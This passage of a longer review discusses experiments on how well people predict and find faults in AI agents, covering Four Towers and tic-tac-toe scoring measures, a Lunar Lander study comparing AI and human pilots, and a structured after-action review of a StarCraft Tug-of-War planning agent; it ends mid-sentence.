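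Loss in value seems the better guide here, since missing an immediate win is a more serious misjudgement than confusing two similar openings. But with this measure, one or two people can determine a small group's average. A researcher who tries both measures and reports the more flattering one could reach either conclusion, so it would be wise to choose the measure before seeing the data.

### One significant result

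The researchers found no significant differences between the eight groups with right-or-wrong scoring, but they did find a significant difference in loss in rank at the first prediction (*F*(7, 78) = 2.21, *p* = 0.042, where *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). The difference came from the 13 people who saw both the on-the-board and best-to-worst displays. They lost 15.4 places on average, close to the 16.5 expected from blind guessing, while the other groups' averages ranged from 5.1 to 10.6. When the researchers removed this group, the remaining seven did not differ significantly (*F*(6, 66) = 0.66, *p* = 0.68).

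More than half the places lost by the group that saw only those two displays came from one wrong answer. Seven of its 13 members named E2 at the first prediction, which accounts for 119 of the group's 200 lost places. On the fourth prediction, everybody in the group was right. People who saw the third display as well lost an average of 6.8 places, less than the 10.6 lost by people with no display. These results are evidence against the idea that the two displays confuse people when shown together, though too many displays may have confused people in Four Towers.

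A *p*-value of 0.042 is also weak evidence when there are several chances to find a difference. If researchers run four independent tests and there is no real effect, they will get at least one result below 0.05 about 19% of the time. This study had four predictions and more than one way of scoring them. The difference could easily be due to chance, though a replication with larger groups might confirm it.

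The measures could also reveal a difference in Four Towers, where scoring predictions as right or wrong had shown none. At the first decision there, a participant who named the agent's second-best quadrant instead of its best lost 59 points, and one who named the third-best lost 315. In ranks, the losses are 1 and 2, which greatly understates the gap between the two mistakes.

Koujalgi and colleagues added up each of the 124 participants' losses over the 14 decisions and found no significant difference among the four groups in rank (*p* = 0.59) or value (*p* = 0.87). They also built a statistical model of the predictions from display group and features of the map, such as whether an enemy tank was present. The procedure for discarding unhelpful variables dropped display group first.

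The overlap measure added little because the groups often tied. Nearly everyone predicted the fifth decision correctly, but the group that saw only saliency maps scored 0.55 there, presumably because a stray vote counted as the group's second choice. The published scores for that group and for the group that saw only reward bars are identical at 13 of the 14 decisions, which may be a copying error.

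These results make it less likely that crude scoring hid a large benefit of the Four Towers displays, but they don't rule out a small one.

### Loss in value in a later experiment

In a 2025 workshop paper, Hamid and colleagues applied loss in value to the experiment in which a list of the agent's top five moves misled people once the game changed course. The list was one of several changes that a team of AI practitioners had made to an explanation system. They had used GenderMag, a method for finding parts of software that don't suit people with different ways of solving problems. The 69 participants watched three games of the tic-tac-toe type and made 17 predictions, 34 of them using the original system and 35 the revised one.

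Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the two versions on one of the 17 predictions, while loss in value showed a visible difference on six. The researchers looked into those six and found that the top-five list had been a good guide in three and out of date in the other three. Without the finer scores, they might not have known which moments to examine.

The researchers identified the six differences by looking at charts, not by testing each one for significance. A finer scale will usually show more differences than a coarse one, including differences due to chance, so finding six rather than one does not by itself show that loss in value is the more accurate measure. The stronger evidence is people's mistaken reliance on the outdated list, which was statistically significant. Women also had significantly smaller losses than men with both versions, a difference that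 right-or-wrong scoring had not revealed. Three of the paper's four authors helped develop the measure, and no independent team has yet given it a comparable trial.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the experiment, found that people who used the revised system gave written answers that showed a better understanding of how the agent worked. Their predictions were no better, and the changes to the system appear to have made them worse. The Four Towers result was similar, but this experiment used a different game and a finer measure of prediction. Crude scoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason why people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting its moves.

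In the workshop paper, Hamid and colleagues also changed the formula to use the absolute value of the loss, because an agent that chooses with some randomness may make a move it values less than the one the participant predicted. This happened at the third prediction on the 36-square board, where the agent took its second choice and 38 people had named its first. Their loss would otherwise be negative and cancel out other people's mistakes in the average, but taking the absolute value penalises them for naming the agent's first choice. A fairer score for such an agent might be the probability it gave to the predicted move, which would not depend on the move it happened to make.

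### When the agent's values are wrong

All of these measures rely on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Dodge and colleagues, whose design the 36-square experiment followed, trained the network on the results of ten sample games for each candidate move. The difference between wins and losses in ten games can easily be off by 0.3 through luck. Training on many positions averages out much of this error, but a gap of 0.0109 between two squares may still mean nothing. Koujalgi's team had not worked out the best play for their game, so they could not check whether the agent ranked the squares correctly. They report that one group predicted significantly worse squares, meaning squares that the agent rated lower. The agent later won by playing E2, the square that did most to lower that group's score.

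This reliance on the agent's own values is mostly reasonable for measuring how well people understand the agent. To predict a misguided agent, an observer has to know what it values, however foolish that is. For instance, the Four Towers agent's inflated penalties affected its choices, so a score that includes them still gives some indication of how close a participant came to the agent's way of choosing.

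Small losses are much less reassuring to someone who has to prevent mistakes. Suppose a faulty agent values a sound move at 0.19 and a disastrous one at 0.20. If an observer predicts the sound move and the agent makes the disastrous one, the loss in value is only 0.01, so the observer gets almost full credit despite failing to foresee the disaster. The agent's fault is that it gives the two moves nearly the same value, so confusing them barely affects a score based on those values.

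Researchers could avoid this by measuring the difference in actual outcomes, or by deciding which actions count as similar. That requires knowledge of the task and some judgement. In Koujalgi and colleagues' basketball example, one researcher might group a two-point jump shot with a three-point one because they look alike, while another might group it with a dunk because both are worth two points. Researchers also need outside knowledge to give partial credit when a system reveals its chosen action but not the values of the alternatives.

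## Lunar lander: predicting an AI pilot and a human pilot

People often predicted the agent's moves wrongly in Four Towers and on the 36-square board, but nobody in those experiments had to predict a human player. Their low scores could mean that AI agents are hard to predict, or only that play in those games is hard to predict. Kandul and colleagues compared the two kinds of player by asking participants to predict whether Lunar Lander landings by an AI and by a human would succeed. People were right about 58% of the time for the AI and 66 to 68% of the time for the human, and they did not notice the difference.

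The researchers propose human predictability as a benchmark for whether an AI system is predictable enough. If people predict an AI's results less accurately than those of a human doing the same job, they will arguably find the AI harder to control. The benchmark is not very demanding in this game, since about a third of the predictions about the human pilot were wrong too.

### The two pilots

In Lunar Lander, the player fires a main engine and side engines to land a spacecraft between two flags before time runs out. Kandul's team ignored fuel and speed and counted each landing as a success or a failure. They chose a game that most participants had never played so that everyone would have about the same experience with it.

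The 119 participants were students at local universities who came to a laboratory at ETH Zurich in June 2022. Each first played 30 practice rounds of the game, which they found very hard. Only 10.5% of their landing attempts succeeded, and most participants never landed.

The AI pilot was a neural network that learned the game through reinforcement learning. Its goal was to land as often as possible, and the researchers gave it no guidance on how to fly. It learned an odd route, tending to steer outside the flags first and then slide along the ground to the pad. People more often try to steady the craft in the middle of the screen and bring it down between the flags.

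Trained agents usually land more reliably than people do, so the researchers equalised the two pilots' success rates. Otherwise participants could have predicted the AI well just by expecting it to succeed every time. Kandul and colleagues note that a person can predict a system from its track record without understanding how it works. A real supervisor would often be able to predict an AI this way.

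### Forty predictions

Each participant predicted the results of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human operator, in separate blocks. Every recording stopped at a random point between half and three quarters of the way through. Participants never saw how a landing ended, so they could not learn from their mistakes. At the end of the session, the researchers picked one landing at random from each block and paid the participant 8 Swiss francs for each of the two they had predicted correctly.

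One group saw an on-screen label throughout that identified the pilot as an AI or a human. The other group did not know who was flying. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each group. The last column averages the results for successful and failed landings, weighted by the 60% of landings that succeeded and the 40% that failed. For example, the average for the AI pilot in the group that saw the label is 0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2 = 58.6.

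| Group | Pilot | Successful landings | Failed landings | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was flying | AI | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Knew who was flying | Human | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Did not know | AI | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Did not know | Human | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

Participants in both groups predicted the human pilot better than the AI pilot, for both successes and failures, and all four differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). In the researchers' statistical model, the overall gap was 9 percentage points, or just under two landings in 20.

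People's predictions of the AI's landings were better than a coin toss, but slightly less accurate than the 60% from always answering "success". With about 2,400 predictions in total, a shortfall of one or two points could easily be chance. Still, there is little evidence that watching the AI fly made people's predictions more accurate than always giving that answer.

However, the 58% does not mean that participants learned nothing from the recordings, as their sensitivity (*d′*) shows. Participants who knew who was flying foresaw 54.2% of the AI's failures and wrongly predicted failure for 38.4% of its successes. From those averages,

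*d′* = *z*(0.542) − *z*(0.384) = 0.11 + 0.30 ≈ 0.4

For the human pilot, the same calculation gives about 0.9. In the group without the label, the figures are 0.4 for the AI and 0.8 for the human. Someone who always answers "success" has a sensitivity of zero, so participants noticed some signs of trouble in the AI's flying, but only about half as well as in the human's.

A sensitivity of 0.4 is too low to raise accuracy much. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a person with that sensitivity who knew the success rate and made the best use of it would be right about 62% of the time. To do this, they would have to predict failure only when they were fairly sure, so they would foresee only about one failure in five. The participants were less accurate overall but foresaw more than half of the failures, which a supervisor might well prefer.

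But they also raised false alarms. When participants who knew who was flying predicted that the AI would fail, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 59% when they predicted that the human would fail. A supervisor who took the controls every time they predicted the AI would fail would therefore interrupt slightly more good landings than bad ones.

Kandul and colleagues think users should weigh the AI's better performance in many real applications against the loss of predictability. They do not conclude that humans should replace AI pilots. Suppose an AI fails in 10 of 100 landings and a human in 40, and a supervisor foresees the same share of each pilot's failures as the participants who saw the label did. About 5 of the AI's failures would surprise the supervisor, compared with about 14 of the human's, so the AI would be the safer pilot even though it is harder to predict. But the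 supervisor would also wrongly expect failure in about 35 of the AI's 90 good landings, and intervening in all of those could cancel much of the AI's advantage.

A supervisor of such an AI might also watch differently from these participants, who earned the same for correctly predicting a success as for correctly predicting a failure. Kandul's team suspect that this equal reward explains why the gap between the pilots was similar for both outcomes. People have more reason to concentrate on spotting failures when failures are rare and serious, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would spot them.

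### Why the AI was harder to predict

The label made no significant difference. If people had been worse at predicting the AI because of their beliefs about machines, the gap should have shrunk or disappeared among those who did not know a machine was flying. The gap was 9.6 points with the label and 7.7 without it.

The label does not seem to have made people more optimistic about the AI either. The figures in the table imply that participants who saw it predicted success for about 55% of both the AI's and the human's landings. Those who did not see it predicted success for 52% and 53%, respectively. Both groups correctly expected the two pilots to do about equally well, but they were less able to tell which of the AI's landings would succeed.

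Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's route. After 30 rounds of practice, participants have some idea of what a human attempt looks like when it is going well or badly. When the AI deliberately steers away from the pad, its flight doesn't fit that idea, and the craft's speed or angle may mean something different than on the usual descent.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that the label had no effect. People predicted both successes and failures less accurately for the AI than for the human, so they probably didn't simply mistake the AI's detour for a failed landing. That mistake would have led them to predict failure more often for the AI than for the human, and they would have done well on the landings that did fail.

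The AI's recordings may also have contained less information about how the flights would end. A craft that still has to slide across the ground to the pad when the recording stops may have more left to go wrong than one in a steady descent. If so, even someone who knew the AI's flying very well would often predict the wrong outcome. The experiment can't separate this explanation from unfamiliarity with the AI's flying, because each pilot always flew in its own style.

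The distinction matters because practice could overcome unfamiliarity but not a lack of information in the recording. Researchers could test this by letting some people watch many of the AI's landings through to the end before making any predictions. They could also train a program to predict the results from the same partial recordings. If the program predicted both pilots' results equally well, the recordings would contain the information and people would be failing to use it.

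The experiment also had only one AI and one human operator. The significance tests suggest that other students would find this AI harder to predict than this human, but they don't show whether the same is true of other pilots. An AI that lost points for touching the ground outside the flags might learn to fly much as people do and be just as easy to predict, and a human with a strange technique might be as hard to predict as this AI. Kandul's team suspect that AI systems often approach problems differently from people and that similar gaps will therefore be common, but one game isn't enough to show how common they are.

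Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) published the individual predictions in *AI_human_predictability*, together with the pilot and the result of each landing. Other researchers could use these data to calculate each participant's sensitivity without a new experiment, which would be more reliable than estimating it from group averages.

### Confidence in the forecasts

After making all their predictions, participants guessed how many of the 20 they had got right for each pilot, or for each block if they did not know who was flying. They earned an extra 2 francs if their guesses were within one of the true number. Their guesses for the two pilots were practically the same, both when they knew who was flying (*p* = 0.82) and when they did not (*p* = 0.96).

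The researchers' statistical model implies that participants' average guess of their own accuracy was about 61% for both pilots, or roughly 12 landings in 20. This was only two or three points above their actual accuracy for the AI and several points below it for the human. On average, people were not badly overconfident about predicting the AI, but they did not notice that they predicted the human better.

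Kandul and colleagues suggest that struggling with a difficult task may have helped people judge their own predictions realistically. But people who thought they were doing somewhat better than chance might have guessed about 60% for any pilot, so the close match between their guess and their actual accuracy for the AI would be partly a coincidence. They guessed the same for the human pilot, which supports this second explanation.

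Participants had little chance to discover the gap because they never learned whether their predictions were right. A supervisor who sees how each job turns out might notice that one system surprises them more often. People can sometimes sense that a prediction is shaky without feedback, but if the participants did, it did not lead them to lower their guesses for the AI.

The guesses covered whole blocks, so they don't show whether people knew which predictions to doubt. The researchers would have needed a confidence rating for every landing to find out. This matters in practice because someone who is right only 58% of the time can still ask for help at the right moments if they know when they are unsure.

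Better players were more confident but no more accurate. According to the model, a participant who had landed in half of their practice rounds guessed their own accuracy at 70%, while one who had never landed guessed 59%. The first participant's actual accuracy was less than one point higher. This agrees with the Four Towers experiment, in which experienced gamers had almost no advantage in predicting the agent.

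The extra confidence was misplaced mainly for the AI. Under the model, this hypothetical skilled player would predict the AI correctly about 59% of the time, far below their guess of 70%, and the human about 68% of the time, close to their guess. This contrast is only approximate, because the model assumes that skill has the same effect on predictions of both pilots. If the contrast holds, skilled players are about right to trust their judgement of other people, but wrong to trust it as much for a machine that flies differently.

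The findings about skill are uncertain. Most participants never landed, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority who did. The link between skill and confidence weakened when the researchers controlled for age, gender and education, though it remained significant (*p* < 0.05). The researchers also did not train some participants to play better than others, so skill may not have caused the confidence. Naturally confident people might have played better or kept trying harder. Still, this evidence gives an organisation little reason to expect that making supervisors better at the AI's task would greatly help them foresee its failures.

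### Beginners predicting beginners

If an unfamiliar style makes a player hard to predict, people should be better at predicting players who think like them. The watch-and-predict experiment in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* provides some indirect support for this. Participants watched human beginners play simple board games, and in most of these the goal was to get a certain number of pieces in a row. The participants had not played the games themselves and saw only one match of each.

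The researchers kept the answers of 304 participants. At each pause, participants had five clicks to spread over the empty squares, based on how confident they were that the player should move there. For example, three clicks on one square and two on another counted as probabilities of 60% and 40%. This let participants express doubts that a single answer would not show. The first pause came as early as the third or fourth move.

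The researchers compared these answers with a computer model of a beginner, which they call the Intuitive Gamer. It looks only one move ahead and gives each empty square a value:

*V* = 2^*m* + 2^*b* + 2^(1 − *d*)

Here *m* is the length of the line the player would make by moving there, and *b* is the length of the opponent's line that the move would block, minus a half because people tend to care more about attack than defence. The distance from the centre, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning moves and moves that block a win get a little extra weight. The model then picks a square at random, with probability proportional to e^*V*.

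Suppose four in a row wins and two squares are equally far from the centre. The attacking square would give the player three in a row but block nothing. The defensive square would stop the opponent from getting three in a row but extend none of the player's own lines. Without the distance term, which is the same for both, the attacking square scores 2³ + 2^(−0.5) = 8.7 and the defensive one scores 2⁰ + 2^2.5 = 6.7, so the model is nearly eight times as likely to choose the attacking square.

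To compare the model with participants, the researchers measured how far apart two sets of probabilities were:

distance = ½ Σₐ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the two probabilities for square *a*. The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. On most boards, the Intuitive Gamer was almost as close to participants' answers as one half of the participants was to the other half. It also described the moves that beginners actually made better than the alternatives did.

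A stronger model, which searched about five moves ahead, matched participants' answers less closely than random choice did. Its average distance from their answers was 0.15 greater than the Intuitive Gamer's, while that of a model that chose squares at random was 0.09 greater. The stronger model often favoured a few good moves that a beginner would find strange, and when its search showed that it would lose, it spread its choices widely.

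The participants also predicted the real players' moves reasonably well. On average, they gave the move a player went on to make about the same probability as the Intuitive Gamer did. They may have done this by working out what they would do themselves. That method would work well for one beginner watching another, but poorly for someone watching an agent that searches further ahead.

No participant watched an AI or an expert, so the experiment did not measure whether such players are harder to predict, though the distances involving the stronger model make that likely. Participants also said where the player *should* move, so their answers may not reflect any insight into that player. The researchers reported probabilities instead of a percentage of correct answers, so the results are not directly comparable with the 66 to 68% for the human lander pilot.

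### Watching an agent learn

The AI in the lander experiment had already learned to fly. People may also have to watch an agent that is still learning, for instance to teach it, and its behaviour changes as they watch. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what observers infer about such an agent. In earlier experiments, people taught the agent while they watched it, so their feedback altered the behaviour they were trying to understand. Hilpert's team asked people to imagine they were teaching the agent, but only let them watch.

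The researchers began by interviewing nine people, who thought aloud as they watched an agent learn to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. Most of the comments they could classify were about the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions or how it learned. They then showed 34 people online three clips of each of two simulated robots, from early, middle and late in training. One robot had to clean up dirt and leave a room without breaking the furniture. The other had to push a box of medicine across a table to a target.

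After each clip, participants estimated as a percentage how far the robot had learned its task. Their estimates rose over time for both robots, but this alone is weak evidence that they could recognise learning, because people who expect a learner to improve would rate later clips higher anyway. Stronger evidence is that participants thought the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the pushing robot was ahead later, which matches the rewards the robots earned. An expectation of steady progress would not produce that reversal, although with only two robots it might be a coincidence.

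Participants also described each robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, making 1,105 separate statements in 816 answers. By the last clips, they had almost stopped saying that the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, so they did revise their ideas as the behaviour changed.

The questions encouraged participants to talk about the robots as if they had minds. A person asked "What goals do you think the robot has?" will probably name some, although a few participants replied that they saw no goals or no learning. The interviews were more open, but they included a question about what was going on in the agent's "brain". One researcher did most of the sorting of statements into themes, and Hilpert and colleagues recommend checking in future work whether several people would sort them the same way.

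Many descriptions credited the robots with more than their learning method involves. In the interviews, one person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. One participant wrote that the cleaning robot had learned what furniture is, and another that it had divided the room into four quadrants and searched them in order. The robot used a table of action values, with one number for each move in each situation. After training, a move that would break a vase had a low value, but nothing in the table represented vases as a kind of object.

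Such a description can still lead to good predictions while the room stays the same. An observer who thinks the robot knows about furniture will expect it to steer around the vases, and by the end of training it usually will. But if someone moved a vase to a new square without changing anything the robot's table takes into account, the observer would still expect the robot to avoid it, while the robot would follow its old values and could drive straight into it. Even an observer who had watched all of the robot's training could fail to predict this, and it is the kind of failure a supervisor would most need to foresee. Hilpert and colleagues did not ask for predictions, so they did not test a case like this.

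## StarCraft Tug-of-War: finding faults with a structured review

Most of the participants described so far had to predict what an agent would do next or whether it would succeed. After Four Towers, the Oregon State team asked people to find faults in an agent's reasoning. The agent played a strategy game called Tug-of-War and planned ahead, so people could read its forecasts of the game and check them. People who followed a fixed review procedure found about three times as many faults as people who studied the same forecasts in their own way, but still missed more than three quarters of them.

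### The game and the planning agent

Tug-of-War is a custom StarCraft II game for two players. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has one base in each lane. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases are still standing after 40 decision points, the player with the weakest base loses.

At each decision point, each player receives 100 minerals, the game's money, and chooses what to buy without seeing the other's choice. A marine building costs 50 minerals, a baneling building costs 75 and an immortal building costs 200. Each building produces one troop of its type every round. Players can build in only one lane at a time. They can also buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 minerals a round to their income. The troops march towards the enemy base and fight without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings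 and banelings beat marines, so the best purchase depends on what the opponent buys.

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a player can have tens of thousands of possible purchases at a single decision. The agent uses one neural network to pick the 20 purchases that look best for itself and the 10 best replies for its opponent. A second network, the transition model, predicts the board at the next decision point for each of these 200 combinations. The agent then repeats the process from each predicted board with five purchases and three replies, which gives up to 3,000 boards two rounds ahead. The first network also estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of these boards.

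The agent works back from these estimates to its next purchase. It assumes that it will always make its own best purchase and that the opponent will make the reply that hurts it most:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ min_b *V*(*s′*)

Here *s* is a board, *a* is the agent's purchase, *b* is the opponent's, and *s′* is the board the transition model predicts after both purchases. *V* is the first network's estimate when the board is two rounds ahead.

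Suppose the agent looks only one round ahead. Depending on the opponent's reply, purchase A leads to a 70% or 40% chance of winning, and purchase B leads to a 60% or 50% chance. The agent rates each purchase by the lower chance, 40% for A and 50% for B, so it buys B. If the first network wrongly valued the 40% board at 90%, A's rating would rise to 70% and the agent would buy A instead. But if the network wrongly valued the 70% board at 90%, A's rating would stay at 40% and the agent would still buy B.

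The researchers used part of the agent's search tree, its branching set of imagined futures, as the explanation display. In the main experiment, participants saw 5 of the agent's 20 candidate purchases: the two it rated highest, the one in the middle and the two it rated lowest. Each row showed one possible future from left to right: the current board, both players' purchases, the predicted board, both players' next purchases and the board predicted after that. Bars at the end of the row divided the agent's forecast among the eight possible endings, in which one of the four bases was either destroyed or left with the lowest health.

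Someone who knows the rules can check a single step in such a row even if they can't judge the agent's whole strategy. Lam's team hoped this would let people find flaws in an agent that plays better than they do.

### The seven steps of the review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader asks the group what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why, and what they should do differently. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted it for a person assessing an AI agent and called the result After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. It has seven steps:

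1. The facilitator explains the domain and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor considers what is supposed to happen at the next decision.
4. The assessor watches and describes what happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor states what they learned from this decision, such as what they would change.
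7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from the whole session.

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review. In the first study, participants also said in step 6 whether they would let the AI make such decisions on their behalf.

The Oregon State researchers cite good evidence for the original method, a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. But the reviews in those studies mostly helped people improve their own performance. In AAR/AI, the reviewer judges an agent's decisions and the agent learns nothing from the discussion, so the older evidence is only a reason to try AAR/AI.

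### Two small studies of how people used it

In Mai and colleagues' study, 11 students thought aloud while reviewing every third decision of a game, with the search tree printed on paper. Many said that the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. One saw no use for the questions, because experience with strategy games was already enough to feel able to understand the agent. Another found some of them repetitive.

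Several participants read more into the tree than it contained. One was certain the agent was trying to destroy the opponent's bottom base, and another described a game plan that went back to the beginning. The tree could not have shown such a plan, since the agent looked only two rounds ahead. These participants may have assumed that the agent planned like a human player.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports this study again and adds a second, in which 22 students reviewed seven decisions. Some saw the search tree on a computer. The others saw only the agent's candidate purchases and a value for each, which is all that an agent without forecasts could have shown. Both groups reviewed the same agent's decisions, so they differed only in how much of its reasoning they could see.

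People with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the display, compared with 20 from the other group. Nine of the 48 and four of the 20 reported problems. All four reports from people without the tree objected to the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its minerals near the end. Some people with the tree instead pointed to specific forecasts that turned out wrong. The numbers are small, and the reports that the paper quotes from the group with the tree came from only four people, but the difference in what they reported makes sense because people without the tree never saw the forecasts.

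A wrong forecast is not necessarily a fault, though. One participant complained that the agent had expected marines but the opponent also sent banelings. Both players choose at the same time, so even an excellent agent will sometimes guess wrong. To score people's reports fairly, the researchers needed moves that would be errors whatever the opponent did. They also needed a comparison group, because a participant who praises the procedure might have done just as well without it.

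### The experiment with a comparison group

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. The researchers used a coin toss to assign 33 of them to the review procedure and 32 to a comparison group. The sessions were held by video call and lasted about two hours, including a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers told all participants that the agent would lose the game and asked them to find problems in what it did.

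The replay paused at the eighth and fifteenth decisions. Each time, participants in both groups predicted which lane the agent would build in and what kinds of things it would buy, then watched what it did. Everyone described the agent's actions, and the reviewers also had to explain why it took them and what they would change.

Both groups then searched the same tree for problems. The comparison group could move around it freely, marking and describing problems. Reviewers chose which row to start with, but had to finish each row before moving to another and could not change it afterwards. For each problem, the interface prompted them to say what was wrong, why, and what they would change. They could also enter their own label.

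The ten bugs on the answer key all began as real mistakes in the agent's forecasts. The researchers wrote scripts to find forecasts that broke the rules of the game, then checked the results by hand. People rarely found some of these bugs in trial sessions, so the researchers edited the display to make nine of the ten easier to see and avoid a floor effect. For example, in one predicted board they changed the number of marines to 21 in a lane with only four marine buildings. Because of these edits, people's scores are weak evidence of how often they would notice the agent's errors at their original size.

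### Tracing one bug

One of the bugs appeared in a row of the tree for the eighth decision. The agent made the same first purchase in this row and the one above it, then bought one marine building in the upper row and two in the lower. In the upper row, the agent's predicted chance of winning was above 99%, by destroying the opponent's top base. In the lower row, its predicted chance was 0.1%, and the prediction was that it would lose its own bottom base.

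An observer can look for the cause of this sudden drop by working through the row. The purchases do not explain it, because one extra marine building should not turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss. The predicted board, with its 21 marines and only four buildings to produce them, is wrong, but extra marines should help the agent, so this error does not explain a predicted defeat either. The only step left is the last one, in which the agent turns the board into a chance of winning. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the chances in this row have probably been reversed.

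The row therefore contains two bugs at the same point, an impossible board and an implausible evaluation. The researchers found it hard to tell which one some participants meant. Their edits had also made both bugs more noticeable by adding marines and changing the forecast outcome from a win to a loss.

The false 0.1% would probably not have changed what the agent bought, because the agent assumes that it will choose its best follow-up, and the row above still showed a 99% chance of winning. Someone watching only the board would therefore have seen no sign of the error.

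The 99% forecast is suspicious too, because the agent went on to lose this game, but it isn't necessarily a fault. A confident forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. One reviewer used the label "overconfidence top lane", but none of the ten bugs on the key was overconfidence in general.

### What reviewers found

| | Reviewers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
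| Recall, all bugs | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, impossible boards | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, wrong evaluations | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision, all bugs | 17.9% | 11.6% |

On average, reviewers earned credit equivalent to 2.3 of the ten bugs, and people in the comparison group 0.8. The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). The evidence for better precision was much weaker (*p* = 0.046), and the difference was not significant for either type of bug on its own. Two bugs in the paper's list also seem to have their types swapped, so the split by type is only approximate.

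The procedure seems to have led people to look at more of the tree without making them careless. Reviewers sent in twice as many reports as the comparison group, which could have raised their recall even if they were no better at recognising bugs, but simply being less selective should have lowered their precision. On average, reviewers sent in 6.9 more reports each and found 1.5 more bugs, so roughly 22% of the additional reports were right, which is at least as high as the comparison group's precision.

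The precision figures are low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. A participant who reported the same bug three times got credit once, but all three reports counted against their precision. Even so, most of what participants in each group reported was not on the list of known errors, so an engineer would have had a lot of checking to do.

The researchers describe reviewers as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug, but this figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, not a ratio of probabilities. Someone with an 8% chance of finding a bug has odds of 8 to 92, or about 0.087. Multiplying those odds by 5.9 gives 0.51, or a 34% chance, which is only about four times the original. Reviewers' recall was 2.9 times that of the comparison group. That is still a big improvement for a procedure that showed people nothing new about the agent.

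More reviewers than comparison participants found each of the ten bugs, so the overall result does not depend on one or two easy ones. Nobody in the comparison group found bug 6 in the paper's list, in which the agent predicts one fewer marine in the top lane after a purchase that affected only the bottom lane. To notice it, a person has to compare three rows and remember that the lanes are independent.

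It is also the only bug the researchers left at its original size. The paper's numbering is slightly inconsistent, so this match is likely but not certain. The researchers also saw no sign that larger exaggerations made bugs easier to find. Still, it would be unwise to expect untrained observers to find many of this agent's faults without the editing.

### From single errors to kinds of error

Many of the labels reviewers typed were of little use, such as "problem2" or "bored". Others named a kind of error, referring to the agent's reasoning ("bad prediction"), the game ("suddenly immortals") or arithmetic ("battlefield counting issues"). One reviewer used the label "number" for a board that should have had nine marines but showed six.

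These three kinds of label correlated with higher scores (0.54 for labels about AI, 0.50 for arithmetic and 0.46 for the game), while the other kinds had small negative correlations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that naming a kind of error may have helped people explain it to themselves and recognise it elsewhere.

A person who understands the display better would probably write better labels and find more bugs anyway, so the labels may not have helped. The paper also describes the correlation as between each category's score and the person's total score. If points earned under a label counted toward both scores, some positive correlation was inevitable. Only reviewers had the label box, and they could leave it empty, so the experiment can't show what labelling adds.

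The idea is still attractive because people can search for a kind of error once it has a name. A reviewer who notices that a base has gained health in one row can check every other row for the same error, or have a computer do it.

### Experts search the tree

The case study by Lam and colleagues shows this happening with people who knew the agent well. Three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours together looking for flaws. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost, and soon found that early decisions were a poor place to look, because the agent estimated about the same chance of winning for most purchases. They had more success examining moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and decisions where the estimates varied widely between purchases.

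The experts found several kinds of impossible forecast. In one, the agent predicted that a base would be almost destroyed after one round but have more health after the next. In another, it predicted that the opponent would have two immortals but no building to produce them. The experts suspected that the agent had seen too few such situations in training. For instance, it usually won its later training games, so its own bases were rarely close to destruction.

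One of the flaws could directly affect the agent's choice. The agent predicted a board on which its bottom base had practically no health left, so the game should have been over, but it simulated another round and estimated some chance of winning from a board that could never exist. That estimate then passed back up the tree and could make a losing purchase look better than a sound one. The bug traced above made a good option look hopeless, which is often harmless because the agent just takes another. Overvaluing a hopeless option is more likely to affect play, because an agent that picks the highest value tends to pick overvalued options.

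After seeing one base gain health, the team wrote a script to look for the same error in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, the agent made the error at its last decision before losing. This does not show that the error caused the defeats, because the script did not search any games the agent won. The experts' explanation also suggests that the error would be common whenever a base was nearly destroyed, which is also when a player is about to lose.

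The case study shows that people who built an agent can find some of its faults in this way, but it had no comparison group, and the experts did not know how many flaws there were to find. The experts' method of choosing where to look may be the case study's most useful result, since the participants in the experiment searched only two decisions, which the researchers had selected because they contained bugs.

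### Rules that the agent's reasoning should not break

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) used the script for rising health as the model for a general method. It adapted CheckList, a way of testing language software, so that a person could write rules for the agent's forecasts and have a computer look for violations.

Some rules concern a single predicted board. A player with no immortal buildings in a lane, for example, should have no immortals there. Transition rules compare a board with the one that the agent expects to follow it, as in the rule that health never rises. Symmetry rules test whether the agent treats equivalent situations alike. If *T* is the transition model and "swap" exchanges the top and bottom lanes, then

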